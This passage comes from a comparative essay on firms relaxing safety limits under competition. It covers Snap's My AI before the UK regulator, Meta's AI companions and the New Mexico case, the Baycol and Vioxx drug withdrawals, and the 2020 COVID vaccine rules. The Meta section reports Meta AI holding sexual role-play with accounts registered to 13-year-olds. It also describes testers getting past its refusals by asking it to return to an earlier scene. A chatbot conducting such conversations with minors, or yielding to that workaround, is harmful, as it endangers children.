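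| What the law requires | What the ICO provisionally found missing | What the fifth version added |
|---|---|---|
| A description of how and why the company uses the data | How My AI used conversations for advertising, and which sensitive data it handled | A step-by-step account of what Snap, OpenAI and Microsoft, which supplied the advertising, did with each message |
| An assessment of whether that use is necessary and proportionate | How a generative AI chatbot differs from ordinary search | A comparison of what people might tell each one |
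| An assessment of the risks to people | The risks of advertising to teenagers, of handling sensitive data on a large scale, and of users not understanding the technology | Seven risks rated for likelihood and severity, and a separate analysis for teenagers |
| Measures to reduce those risks | Extra protection for teenagers, in the two versions written before the launches | Answers adjusted for age, and a way for parents to see whether their child used My AI |

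If the ICO had made its notice final, Snap might have had to withdraw My AI from British users until it had an adequate assessment (ICO, 2023).

In the first four versions of its risk assessment, Snap rated the risk to teenagers as "high" even after its safeguards, and marked that risk "accepted". This looked worse than any omission. Taken literally, it meant Snap was willing to release the chatbot at that level of risk, and the law would have obliged it to consult the ICO before the launch. Snap said the entry was a mistake. A senior executive said in a signed witness statement that meetings in the days before the launch had settled on "medium", and that nobody had noticed the error carrying over between versions. The ICO noted inconsistencies in what Snap had told it but accepted this explanation.

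The ICO closed the case on 21 May 2024 without an enforcement notice. It concluded that Snap had complied with the law as of 22 November 2023, almost nine months after the first launch. The finding covered the quality of the assessment. The regulator did not endorse Snap's judgments about risk, such as its view that people would, if anything, be more guarded with My AI than with older online services.

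Snap let parents switch My AI off on a teenager's account. In 2023 it moved a warning against sharing sensitive information to a support page, and that December it revised the notice people see when they first open the chatbot. In *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (ICO, 2024), the regulator told other companies to deal with these risks before bringing generative AI products to market.

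A check on Snap's compliance with a 2014 settlement led to a separate FTC inquiry into My AI. On 16 January 2025 the FTC referred a complaint about alleged harm to young users to the US Department of Justice, according to its *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission In the Matter of Snap, Inc* (2025). It announced the referral but did not release the complaint. The Los Angeles Times' *FTC refers Snap complaint alleging its chatbot harms young users* (2025) reported that two commissioners opposed the decision. One of them, Ferguson, called the closed meeting that approved it "farcical" in his *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson In the Matter of Snap, Inc* (2025).

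Snap replied that My AI had rigorous safety measures, according to Reuters' *US FTC refers complaint about Snapchat use of AI chatbot* (2025). The FTC gave no further detail about the alleged harm, so the referral adds little to what the British case had established.

### "I won't miss on this"

Meta began more cautiously and then loosened its limits, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025). The newspaper relied largely on unnamed people who knew of the decisions. At Defcon, a hacker conference, in 2023, contestants tried to make several companies' chatbots misbehave. Meta's was much harder to provoke than its rivals', but also more boring. Product managers later told staff that Mark Zuckerberg was upset that the team was playing it too safe. Meta then relaxed its rules and allowed explicit content in romantic role-play, despite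 staff warnings that minors would be able to use bots that would engage in sexual role-play and that adults would have access to sexualized characters presented as children.

If this account is right, the case is close to a reset, because Meta relaxed a limit after a comparison with its rivals even though that comparison had shown that its safeguards worked. However, a chatbot is worse if it refuses too many harmless requests from adults. The staff's warnings were mainly about minors, whom Meta could have protected better while giving adults more freedom.

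In autumn 2024, Zuckerberg complained that managers had been slow to build more humanlike bots and asked why the bots needed such strict limits. "I missed out on Snapchat and TikTok, I won't miss on this," he said, according to employees familiar with his remarks. The remark came too late to explain a decision made in 2023, but it suggests that he thought Meta would lose a lot by waiting, as it had before it answered TikTok with Reels.

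The Journal also reported that Zuckerberg at first vetoed a proposal to restrict companion bots to older teenagers. Late in 2024, after staff enlisted more senior executives, he agreed to bar accounts registered to teenagers from bots that other users had made. A Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted adding safeguards.

From January 2025 the Journal's reporters held hundreds of test conversations. Meta AI, the company's main assistant, engaged in sexual role-play with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. It often refused at first, but the testers could regularly get past the refusals by asking it to return to an earlier scene. Meta called the tests manipulative and said such use was "hypothetical". But a Meta employee had written that testers could get inappropriate content "within a few prompts", even after telling the AI they were 13.

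Meta responded to the findings by blocking sexual role-play in its main assistant for accounts registered to minors. Shortly before publication, the Journal found that the assistant still often allowed such role-play when a user merely claimed to be underage.

### The rules that Meta called a mistake

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which defined the chatbot behavior that staff and contractors should treat as acceptable. It allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Global News carried the report under the headline *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

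Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the passages were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which prohibited such conversations with minors. He admitted that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently.

The document is better evidence than the Journal's unnamed sources because Meta acknowledged it. It records what the company was willing to let its chatbots do, so it is something like a written release threshold. The published parts do not show whether Meta had ever had a stricter written rule, or whether a rival's product influenced this one. The failure also differs from the one alleged over Bard, where reviewers objected, because at Meta the people who should have stopped the rule approved it.

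Several US senators wrote to Meta within days. In September 2025, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2025) published a letter asking whether Meta would end minors' access to its chatbots. Meta added rules for teenagers, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, but let at least some of them use AI companions until January 2026.

### The New Mexico documents

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, before the AI companions came out. Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) reported that the state won an argument in November 2025 over whether its case could include chatbot records. Some of the emails and messages the state obtained became public on 26 January 2026, and Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) described them.

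Senior safety staff at Meta had objected. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to create under-18 romantic characters for adults. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that sexual interactions might become teenagers' main use of the companions and asked whether Meta wanted to be known for that.

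Zuckerberg seems to have agreed with his staff on Sinha's point. In February 2024, one employee relayed that Zuckerberg wanted to block romance between adults and underage characters, and explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers. According to the summary of a meeting that month, he also wanted the rules to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to let adults have racier conversations. In March, two employees discussed his rejection of parental controls. One wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for a way to turn the chatbots off, but that the managers in charge of AI had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg.

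Stone accused New Mexico of "cherry-picking" and said that even these documents showed Zuckerberg ruling out explicit chatbots for younger users. That message does support him, and the filing contained nothing Zuckerberg wrote himself. The best evidence of an override is Zuckerberg's refusal of parental controls, though it rests on a colleague's report of his decision. If he did order a ban on underage romantic characters, Meta enforced it poorly. In 2025 the Journal found such characters made by users, and one was still available two months after the newspaper sent Meta transcripts.

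Damon McCoy, a computer scientist who testified for the state, cited internal tests in which Meta's chatbots broke the company's content rules up to 67% of the time, according to NYU's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. Meta had therefore measured the problem, but 67% was the worst result and testers usually try to provoke violations, so the figure is not an estimate of how often ordinary teenagers saw such content.

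### The judgment and the appeal

The $375 million verdict in March 2026 penalized Meta for misleading people about its platforms, not for its chatbots as such. The jury counted 75,000 violations and set the maximum fine of $5,000 for each, according to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). Chatbots came up in the second phase, when Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided whether the platforms were a public nuisance. In August, citing an expert on online child exploitation, he found that the platforms' harms extended to sexualized chatbot conversations.

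The judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and to prevent children from having "romantic or sexualized" interactions with its chatbots, as KSL NewsRadio reported. He also restricted some uses by adults. The order applies only in New Mexico and gives Meta no deadline, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). Meta said it would appeal and was confident in its record of protecting teenagers.

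The judge declined to restrict Meta's use of autoplay, infinite scrolling and algorithmic recommendations, because other platforms use them too and a ban on Meta alone would harm the company. His reasoning is similar to the allowance for what competitors do that some AI companies have written into their safety policies, but he did not apply it to sexualized chatbot conversations with children.

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, expected the appeal to take "months, if not years", according to KANW (2026). He was also working with state lawmakers on bills that would cover AI chatbots, and a federal case brought by 29 other states was about to go to trial in California (Fortune, 2026). By October Meta had agreed to a large multistate settlement. Calvert (2026) objected to the New Mexico ruling in *Lessons from New Mexico*, arguing that states should not use nuisance law to make judges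 redesign services that carry speech.

### What made each company tighten its limits

| | Snapchat's My AI | Meta's AI companions |
|---|---|---|
| Who raised the alarm inside | Nobody, on the public record, though the company's own assessment rated the risk to teenagers "high" | Heads of child safety, safety and global policy, and other staff |
| Who decided | Senior executives, whom the ICO did not name | Zuckerberg, according to employees and internal messages |
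| What came before tighter limits | The regulator's preliminary notice | Staff lobbying in 2024, press reports in 2025, and a trial due in February 2026 |

Snap produced its new assessment 47 days after the ICO threatened to halt My AI in Britain. Meta removed teenagers' access to AI companions in January 2026, pending a new version, about two years after Sinha's objection. It announced the change the week before the court documents became public and about two weeks before the trial began. The timing suggests that the case influenced the decision, but Meta had already been under pressure from the press and Congress for months. The judge's order came too late to explain the removal.

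The comparison is somewhat unfair to Meta. Snap mostly had to improve a document and add some protections, while Meta gave up part of a product that its chief executive considered a priority. The ICO could also threaten to take the product away from users, which Meta's safety staff could not do.

Snap and Meta each said their most damaging record was an error. But Snap's team had repeated the "high" rating in four versions, and staff from three parts of Meta had approved the rules on children. Both explanations may be true, but if so, nobody with the authority to correct either record had read it closely before the product reached teenagers.

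## Medicines: cerivastatin and rofecoxib

Snap and Meta could offer teenagers a chatbot without permission, but a drug company needs a regulator's approval before selling a new medicine. Outside emergencies such as the coronavirus pandemic, the regulator applies the same rule whether or not a competitor is already on the market. Medicines are therefore a way to test whether outside approval is enough to protect the public from a race between companies.

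In the late 1990s the German company Bayer and the American company Merck each launched a drug when a competitor's was already on sale. Bayer withdrew its cholesterol drug, cerivastatin (Baycol), in 2001 after patients died of muscle breakdown. Merck withdrew its painkiller, rofecoxib (Vioxx), in 2004 after patients who took it in a trial had more heart attacks and strokes than those who didn't.

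### What the regulator decides

A company first tries a new drug on a few people to look for obvious harm (phase 1), then on patients to find a workable dose (phase 2), and then on larger groups, usually comparing it with a placebo or an existing treatment (phase 3). In the United States, it sends the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which judges whether the demonstrated benefits outweigh the known risks. If they do, the FDA approves the drug for particular uses and doses, along with a label that describes its dangers to doctors. Once the drug is on sale, doctors can report suspected side effects, and the company must pass the reports it receives to the FDA.

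Trials before approval are usually too small to reveal rare harm. The FDA approved each of the statins, the class of cholesterol drugs that includes cerivastatin, after several thousand patient-years of use, according to Psaty, Furberg and colleagues (2004) in *Potential for Conflict of Interest in the Evaluation of Suspected Adverse Drug Reactions*. Cerivastatin taken alone later turned out to cause severe muscle breakdown in about 5 of every 10,000 patients a year. A set of trials with 3,000 patient-years would contain 1.6 such cases on average and have a 20% chance of containing none.

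The FDA can judge only what a company submits, and the company chooses which doses to propose, which trials to run and what to compare the drug with. After approval, the company sets the price, pays for the advertising and studies the early warnings. Psaty and colleagues point out that the FDA's reporting rules at the time left it unclear who had to act on those warnings.

### A weak statin in a crowded market

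Five statins were already on sale when Bayer launched cerivastatin in the United States in February 1998. The drug was very potent per milligram, but the FDA had approved it only at 0.2 and 0.3 mg, doses that lowered LDL, the harmful kind of cholesterol, by at most 28%. Atorvastatin (Lipitor), approved six months before cerivastatin, could lower it by up to 60%. The newsletter Pharmacist's Letter noted the difference in *Baycol (cerivastatin) from Bayer*.

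Bayer priced Baycol aggressively, and sales picked up once it offered higher doses, according to a business-school case by Zohar (2006). The company applied to sell 0.4 mg in August 1998 and 0.8 mg in September 1999. It hoped that 0.8 mg would make Baycol as effective as rival drugs. An internal letter from June 1999 contained an estimate that the dose would add $25 million a month in sales (Associated Press, in News On 6, *$100 million lawsuit questions Bayer's handling of recalled cholesterol drug*, 2003). By that estimate, each week without the new dose cost Bayer nearly $6 million in sales.

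Lawyers suing Bayer also produced 1997 letters between executives at Bayer and its marketing partner, which warned that "simple and safe" (quoted in Time's *Bayer's Bitter Pill*) no longer seemed to work as a promotional message. The warning suggests that the companies did not expect safety to sell a drug that was weaker than its competitors, though a few words chosen by opposing lawyers are thin evidence.

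By July 1999 Bayer had tested a 1.6 mg dose of cerivastatin, and about 12% of patients had more than ten times the normal level of creatine kinase, an enzyme that damaged muscle releases into the blood. Company scientists decided that it would be unacceptable to study this dose in a broad population. On 2 August a company committee agreed not to publish the trial because so many patients had raised levels. Seven weeks later Bayer applied for approval of a 0.8 mg dose.

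The application looked reasonable on its face. The same scientists had found that side effects increased exponentially between 0.8 and 1.6 mg, so halving the dose reduced the danger by much more than half. But for the same reason, anything that raised the amount of the drug in a patient's blood could be very dangerous, and Bayer already had reports suggesting that another common medicine did this.

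### The danger with gemfibrozil

All statins can, rarely, cause rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue that can clog the kidneys and is sometimes fatal. Within about 100 days of the American launch, Bayer had reports of seven cerivastatin patients with rhabdomyolysis or similar signs of muscle damage. Six were in the United States, and five of those were also taking gemfibrozil, a drug that lowers other fats in the blood.

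Only about 1.5% of cerivastatin users took gemfibrozil. Psaty and colleagues calculated that the probability of five of the six patients taking it by coincidence was about 1 in 220 million. Doctors might have been more likely to report patients who were on both drugs, since an older statin was already known to interact with gemfibrozil, but that could hardly explain such an extreme pattern.

In a study published in 2002, the Finnish researcher Janne Backman and colleagues needed only ten volunteers and three days of treatment to measure the interaction between gemfibrozil and cerivastatin. On average, gemfibrozil made 0.3 mg of cerivastatin act like 1.7 mg. Patients who took gemfibrozil with an ordinary dose of cerivastatin could therefore receive the equivalent of more than 1.6 mg, a dose Bayer's scientists had rejected. In December 1999, a Bayer committee recommended a study of the interaction,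 and it saw that study's results in April 2001.

| Date | Dose | Evidence of muscle damage |
|---|---|---|
| May 1998 | 0.2 and 0.3 mg on sale | Five of six American patients were also taking gemfibrozil |
| May 1999 | FDA approves 0.4 mg | Label advises against gemfibrozil in most cases |
| July 1999 | Bayer rejects wider study of 1.6 mg | About 12% of patients in the trial had severe warning signs |
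| December 1999 | 0.8 mg under review | Label prohibits gemfibrozil, and an internal analysis finds ten times the risk of other statins even without it |
| July 2000 | FDA approves 0.8 mg | FDA's reviewer identifies thin, older women as especially at risk |
| August 2001 | Bayer withdraws the drug | 31 deaths reported in the United States |

A faster ban on the combination might not have helped much. In the six months to August 1999, 63% of the confirmed rhabdomyolysis patients had been taking both drugs. Between March and July 2000, after the ban appeared on the label, the figure was still 62%. Some doctors may not have read the label or known what else their patients were taking.

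### What Bayer knew about the drug on its own

The December 1999 analysis threatened Bayer more because it concerned patients who took cerivastatin without gemfibrozil. In March 2000, company scientists wrote that the drug "substantially elevates risk for rhabdomyolysis compared with other statins". Another analysis, which ran to May, put the reporting rate at 20 times that of atorvastatin, with a plausible range of 11 to 38. Psaty and colleagues found no sign that Bayer had shown these comparisons to regulators, doctors or patients before the FDA approved 0.8 mg.

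In Harder's article *Dangerous Practices*, Bayer's lawyer, Joseph Piorkowski, replied that the company had given the FDA all the information the law required. He added that the best study available at the time, which Bayer never published, suggested the danger was limited to people taking both drugs. Psaty and colleagues countered that the study was too small and had counted milder muscle problems instead of rhabdomyolysis.

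Brian Strom, an epidemiologist who wrote an article for Bayer to submit to the same journal, argued that doctors' reports were too patchy for reliable comparisons between drugs, and that Bayer had acted promptly once rigorous studies were available. His caution is reasonable when one drug has two or three times as many reports as another, because publicity or differences between patients can produce such a gap. They are much less likely to account for a 20-fold difference. Bayer also relied on this kind of comparison when it withdrew the drug. *Market withdrawal of Baycol (cerivastatin)* (2001), its letter to doctors, cites a higher reporting rate than for other statins, especially when patients also took gemfibrozil, but also when they took the 0.8 mg dose alone. Bayer's scientists had seen much the same pattern 20 months earlier.

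Neither side in this argument was neutral. Lawyers for patients had paid all four writers of the critical review as expert witnesses, and Strom had been an expert for the defense. The company documents came from a trial in Texas, where a court made Bayer release confidential records about the drug for the first time (Marwick, 2003, *Bayer is forced to release documents over withdrawal of cerivastatin*). The jury in that trial cleared Bayer of liability (The Daily Record, 2003, *Texas jury finds Bayer Corp. not liable*). The verdict covered one man's injury, so it doesn't settle whether Bayer should have shared its analyses, but the jurors, who heard both sides, were less impressed by the documents than later readers were.

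Those documents also describe how Bayer marketed the highest dose, 0.8 mg. In April 2001, executives agreed that the company should stop releasing free samples of it. Two months later an employee wrote that "a decision was apparently made to use up the currently existing inventory". The man who sued had received 0.8 mg samples from his doctor in May, the month Bayer wrote to doctors stressing that treatment should start at 0.4 mg.

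### Deaths compared with other statins

FDA scientists led by Judy Staffa counted the fatal cases of rhabdomyolysis that doctors and companies had reported in the United States by June 2001. Psaty and colleagues reproduce their figures:

| Statin | Prescriptions, millions | Reported deaths | Deaths per million prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerivastatin | 9.8 | 31 | 3.16 |
| Lovastatin | 99.2 | 19 | 0.19 |
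| Simvastatin | 116.1 | 14 | 0.12 |
| Atorvastatin | 140.4 | 6 | 0.04 |
| Pravastatin | 81.4 | 3 | 0.04 |
| Fluvastatin | 37.4 | 0 | 0 |

Cerivastatin's rate was about 36 times that of the other statins combined. The gap was smaller when patients who also took gemfibrozil were excluded, but the rate was still 10 to 50 times higher than for other statins. The FDA linked the drug to at least 52 deaths worldwide, and later counts reached about 100, according to Pharmafile's *Bayer denies Lipobay cover-up* (2003).

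Death reports miss many cases, so hospital records are a useful check. David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues examined the records of more than 250,000 patients on cholesterol drugs. Patients who took cerivastatin alone were about 12 times as likely to develop rhabdomyolysis as those who took other statins. Among patients who took cerivastatin with gemfibrozil or a similar drug, about one in ten developed the condition within a year. The estimate for the combination is imprecise because the study found only 24 cases in total, but even its lower limit is nearly 4% a year.

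The higher dose was probably a bad deal for Bayer too. It was on sale for just over a year and would have brought in about $300 million if the company's forecast was right. Bayer paid $125 million to settle its first 450 or so cases. At the same average cost, the 2,861 lawsuits it had agreed to settle by September 2004 would total about $800 million. The comparison is rough because some of those patients had taken lower doses.

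### Vioxx and the VIGOR trial

Ordinary anti-inflammatory painkillers such as naproxen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 reduces inflammation, while blocking COX-1 can damage the stomach lining. Drug companies therefore developed painkillers that act mainly on COX-2. Celebrex (celecoxib) reached the American market about four months before Vioxx (rofecoxib), going by the dates in *The Tell-Tale Heart*, a study of heart attacks in Boston. The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999.

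Merck then set out to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach. Its VIGOR trial (Vioxx Gastrointestinal Outcomes Research) assigned 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis to take either 50 mg of rofecoxib once a day or 500 mg of naproxen twice a day. The drugs relieved arthritis equally well, and rofecoxib roughly halved the number of serious stomach problems, according to the review *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*.

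*Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* reports that about 0.5% of the rofecoxib patients had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of the naproxen patients. With about 4,000 people in each group, that is roughly 20 heart attacks against four. If the drugs were equally risky, a gap that large would appear by chance in fewer than one in 500 trials.

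The published article understated the gap. Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, editors of the New England Journal of Medicine, reported in *Expression of Concern* that the data the journal received omitted three heart attacks, all in the rofecoxib group. Leaving them out lowers the ratio of heart attacks between the two groups from about five to about four. That is still a large difference, so readers of the original article had enough information to be worried.

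Merck and its consultants argued that naproxen had prevented heart attacks and that rofecoxib had not caused any. This was plausible because naproxen makes blood less likely to clot, somewhat as aspirin does. The VIGOR trial could not test the idea, since no patients took a placebo. But naproxen would have had to prevent four out of five heart attacks to explain the whole difference between the two drugs.

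Jüni and colleagues (2004), in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, pooled 11 observational studies and estimated that naproxen lowered the risk of a heart attack by only about 14%. If that were right and rofecoxib were harmless, the 20 heart attacks in the rofecoxib group should have been matched by about 17 in the naproxen group, but there were only four. They also combined the randomized trials finished by the end of 2000 and found that rofecoxib roughly doubled the risk of a heart attack, whatever the comparison drug. Those trials included only 52 heart attacks, too few to rule out some protection from naproxen but plenty to justify a trial designed to find out.

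### Twenty-two months to change a label

Merck gave the VIGOR results to the FDA in June 2000. An FDA advisory committee discussed them in February 2001, and the label gained a warning about heart attacks in April 2002. Meanwhile, Merck advertised rofecoxib heavily, and the cardiologist Eric Topol complained of a "relentless series of publications" from Merck's employees and consultants defending its safety. Outside scientists urged the FDA to demand another safety trial, but the agency asked only for label changes, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*.

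Merck also did not promptly give the FDA an analysis of other rofecoxib trials, in which patients on the drug died at about three times the rate of those on a placebo. Researchers found the analysis when they later studied Merck's records. The safety report Merck filed in July 2001 counted only deaths during treatment, and showed 29 among 1,067 patients on rofecoxib against 17 among 1,075 on placebo. Companies often analyze side effects this way, but the method can hide harm if people stop taking a drug because it has made them ill.

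The dispute ended with APPROVe (Adenomatous Polyp Prevention on Vioxx), a trial in which Merck tested whether 25 mg of rofecoxib a day prevented growths in the colon. About 2,600 people took part, and 3.5% of those on rofecoxib had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 1.9% on placebo. The extra risk appeared after 18 months of treatment. Because the comparison was with a placebo, naproxen could not explain it. Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004.

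By then more than 80 million people had taken the drug. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (2026) applies APPROVe's 16 extra events per 1,000 patients to all of them, which gives about 1.3 million extra heart attacks and strokes. That estimate is probably far too high, because many people take a painkiller for only a few weeks. The same study explains why doctors' reports revealed Baycol's danger sooner than Vioxx's. Rhabdomyolysis is so rare that a doctor who sees a case will suspect a drug, but heart attacks are common in older people even without painkillers.

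Merck rejected the criticism. In *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, its representative Heinley (2006) called any suggestion of improper conduct "simply false" and said that the drug had worked for many patients whom nothing else had helped. The company had paid for the trial that proved the danger, and it withdrew the drug voluntarily. According to Chemistry World, Merck won most of the cases that went to trial before it agreed in 2007 to settle for $4.85 billion. Vioxx had earned more than $2.5 billion a year (Berman, 2021), so the settlement equaled about two years of sales.

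### How much of this was competition?

| Decision | Evidence that a rival influenced it |
|---|---|
| Bayer's move to 0.8 mg | Strong: reported aim of matching rival drugs, and a written sales forecast |
| Bayer's decision not to publish the 1.6 mg trial | Indirect: the minutes mention side effects, which would have hurt sales |
| Bayer's 18-month wait to prohibit gemfibrozil | Timing only |
| Merck's choice to compare Vioxx with naproxen in VIGOR | Timing, and a similar trial of Celebrex |
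| Merck's defense of Vioxx after VIGOR | Timing only |

Bayer's higher doses come close to a reset. The company accepted more risk to catch up with stronger drugs, and its safety evidence had worsened by the time it applied for approval of the 0.8 mg dose. But a higher dose also lowers cholesterol further, so Bayer was offering patients something in return for the risk, whereas skipping tests to launch a phone ten days early doesn't make the phone any better.

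The case against Merck depends less on a rival. By continuing to sell Vioxx after VIGOR raised the known risk, Merck in effect accepted more risk than before. Vioxx was earning billions, so Merck had reason to do this even without competition from Celebrex. Prospect's *How Merck made a killing*, which draws on Merck's internal documents, blames the potential for big profits for the company's poor judgment about safety.

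The makers of Celebrex were no more careful with their evidence. Fontanarosa, Rennie and DeAngelis point out in *Postmarketing Surveillance* (2004) that, in a trial meant to show fewer stomach problems, the researchers submitted six months of data for publication when they already had twelve, which made the drug look safer. Both trials fit a contest to sell the painkiller that caused the fewest stomach problems. Such a contest gives a company a strong reason to measure stomach problems and much less reason to pay for a trial of heart risks.

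### Did approval fail?

The approval rule mostly held up under competition. Neither company sold its drug before the FDA approved it, and nothing on the public record suggests that the FDA accepted weaker evidence because a competing drug was already on sale. Competition did affect choices the rule left to the companies, most clearly Bayer's choice of dose. The approval decision also didn't cover Merck's choice of comparison drug, the marketing of both drugs or the handling of early warnings.

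The approval of 0.8 mg of cerivastatin comes closest to a failure of review. The FDA's own reviewer had identified a group of patients at higher risk. The agency also held the reports from which Bayer's scientists had calculated that cerivastatin was more dangerous than other statins, so it could have made the same comparison. But the law that had funded faster approvals through company fees since 1992 barred the FDA from spending those fees on the safety of drugs already on sale. In *Failing the Public Health*, Topol blamed both Merck and the FDA for the delay over rofecoxib, and the same division of blame seems fair for cerivastatin.

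Competitors' products should have made it easier to stop both drugs. With five other statins available, patients would have lost little if Bayer had suspended sales in 1999. Catherine DeAngelis, the editor of the journal that published the Baycol papers, estimated that Vioxx was the best choice for perhaps 1 million of the 20 million people taking it when Merck withdrew it. AI companies have argued for weaker safeguards on the grounds that rivals' products already pose the danger. A safer rival to a medicine is a reason to demand more of that medicine, because patients can switch. But the FDA weighed a new drug's benefits against its known risks, and did not require it to be as safe as the drugs already on sale.

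Regulators and companies could act quickly on early reports of harm. Between September 1998 and July 1999, doctors reported 15 cases of a dangerous bowel blockage in infants who had received a new vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea. American health officials recommended postponing its use, and the manufacturer stopped selling it. A large study later confirmed the link. Bayer, by contrast, received seven reports within 100 days of launching cerivastatin and kept it on sale for three more years.

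The next new statin was AstraZeneca's Crestor (rosuvastatin), which went on sale in September 2003. An AstraZeneca executive told Harder that no other statin had been tested so thoroughly before launch, and that the company had never sold a high dose that caused side effects in early trials. He did not say whether Baycol had influenced that decision. Graham still considered Crestor unsafe, but his superiors at the FDA disagreed.

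## Coronavirus vaccines in 2020

Patients taking Baycol or Vioxx could have switched to another drug, but in early October 2020 the United States had no approved coronavirus vaccine. The virus had already killed more than 210,000 people there, according to BioSpace's *White House Reverses Course, Approves New FDA COVID-19 Vaccine Guidelines*. Waiting for better evidence therefore meant more deaths as well as lost sales, so accepting more risk than usual could be right regardless of what rivals were doing.

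Even so, the leading Western companies waited for results from large final-stage trials before applying to release their vaccines. Russia registered its Sputnik V vaccine before the final-stage trial had begun.

### How a vaccine trial hides its results from the company

Pfizer planned a final-stage (phase 3) trial of 30,000 people and expanded it to 44,000 in September 2020, TribLive reported. Even a trial that large can miss rare harm. If half the volunteers got the vaccine and half got a placebo, a side effect that affects one person in 10,000 would appear about twice on average and would have an 11% chance of not appearing at all.

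During the trial, the volunteers, their doctors and the company do not know who received the vaccine. An independent data monitoring board of doctors and statisticians can find out. It compares the groups at points fixed in advance, usually after a certain number of infections, and advises the company whether to continue.

A trial's data monitoring board makes it harder for a company to respond to a rival's good news by announcing its own results when they happen to look good. If statisticians check a useless vaccine five times as the data come in, and apply the usual 5% standard each time, the chance that it will look effective at least once is about 14%. Trials that plan several checks therefore use a stricter standard for each.

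### The two-month rule

In an emergency, the FDA can authorize a product that it has not fully approved. The product must be for a serious or life-threatening disease, its known and potential benefits must outweigh its risks, and there must be no adequate approved alternative available. The standard for effectiveness is only that it be reasonable to believe the product "may be effective". The FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, this way in March 2020, then withdrew the authorization in June because the drug did not work against the coronavirus.

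The FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020), published on 6 October, set a higher standard for vaccines because millions of healthy people might take them. The FDA asked for at least one well-designed phase 3 trial with an estimated efficacy of 50% or more, meaning that vaccinated people were at most half as likely to fall ill. It also asked for a median follow-up of at least two months after the last dose, meaning that at least half the participants had been followed for that long.

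Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's vaccine division, said that most side effects appear within two to three months of vaccination. Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, might appear after about six weeks, according to The Washington Post's *White House clears Food and Drug Administration coronavirus vaccine standards*. Two months of follow-up was a compromise, since some harm could take longer to appear. Marks told a colleague that the World Health Organization (WHO) had proposed stricter criteria. Two FDA officials, Krause and Gruber (2020), argued in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* that public confidence would depend on how rigorous the criteria were, including the length of follow-up.

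### The White House objects

The rule made it almost impossible to authorize a vaccine before the presidential election on 3 November, because half of all trial participants had to be two months past their second dose. Pfizer's first volunteers joined in late July, had their second dose about a month later and reached two months around the end of October, but Pfizer was still enrolling people in September.

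The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, which Democrats controlled, later published internal messages and testimony from Stephen Hahn, who ran the FDA in 2020. Hahn said that White House chief of staff Mark Meadows and other officials had objected to the 60 days, and that he himself had opposed changing the text. On 23 September, President Trump called the plan "a political move" that the White House might not approve.

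White House officials gave a different account. One said they saw "no clinical or medical reason" for the requirement, and officials told the FDA that drug companies had objected to it, according to reports collected in KFF Health News' *White House Stops FDA From Issuing High Vaccine Safety Standards For EUA*. Fierce Pharma's *After White House seeks to block tougher COVID-19 vaccine guidelines, FDA releases* (2020) reported that Pfizer, the only company that might have applied before the election, said it had not objected. Two officials quoted in KUNC's *FDA Releases Long-Awaited COVID-19 Vaccine Guidance* (2020) denied that anyone had blocked the guidance. Their denial is hard to reconcile with an exchange on 29 September in which Marks proposed that the FDA decide by the end of the day whether to call the guidance "DOA" (dead on arrival).

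On 6 October the FDA put the criteria in an appendix to briefing papers for its outside advisers, without asking the White House for approval. Meadows called Hahn later that day to say the formal guidance could go ahead.

Publishing the guidance may have changed little. The FDA had already told companies during the summer what it wanted. The guidance had no legal force, and the agency's power came mainly from its ability to refuse an application.

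That power came under more pressure in December, when Britain authorized Pfizer's vaccine while the FDA was still reviewing it. Meadows summoned Hahn and Marks to his office the same day. On 11 December Trump publicly told Hahn to get the vaccines out "NOW", and reporters learned that Meadows had told Hahn to authorize the vaccine by that night or resign. The FDA authorized it that day.

The threat probably affected the timing by hours or days at most. The FDA's advisers had met on 10 December, and that evening Hahn had told Meadows the agency would go ahead. Nothing in the published messages suggests that the FDA accepted weaker evidence because Britain had approved a vaccine first.

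### A pledge by nine companies

On 8 September, four weeks before the guidance came out, the heads of AstraZeneca, BioNTech, GlaxoSmithKline, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi signed a joint promise. According to Pfizer's *COVID-19 Vaccine Maker Pledge*, they would apply for approval or emergency authorization only after showing that a vaccine was safe and effective in a phase 3 trial that met the requirements of regulators such as the FDA.

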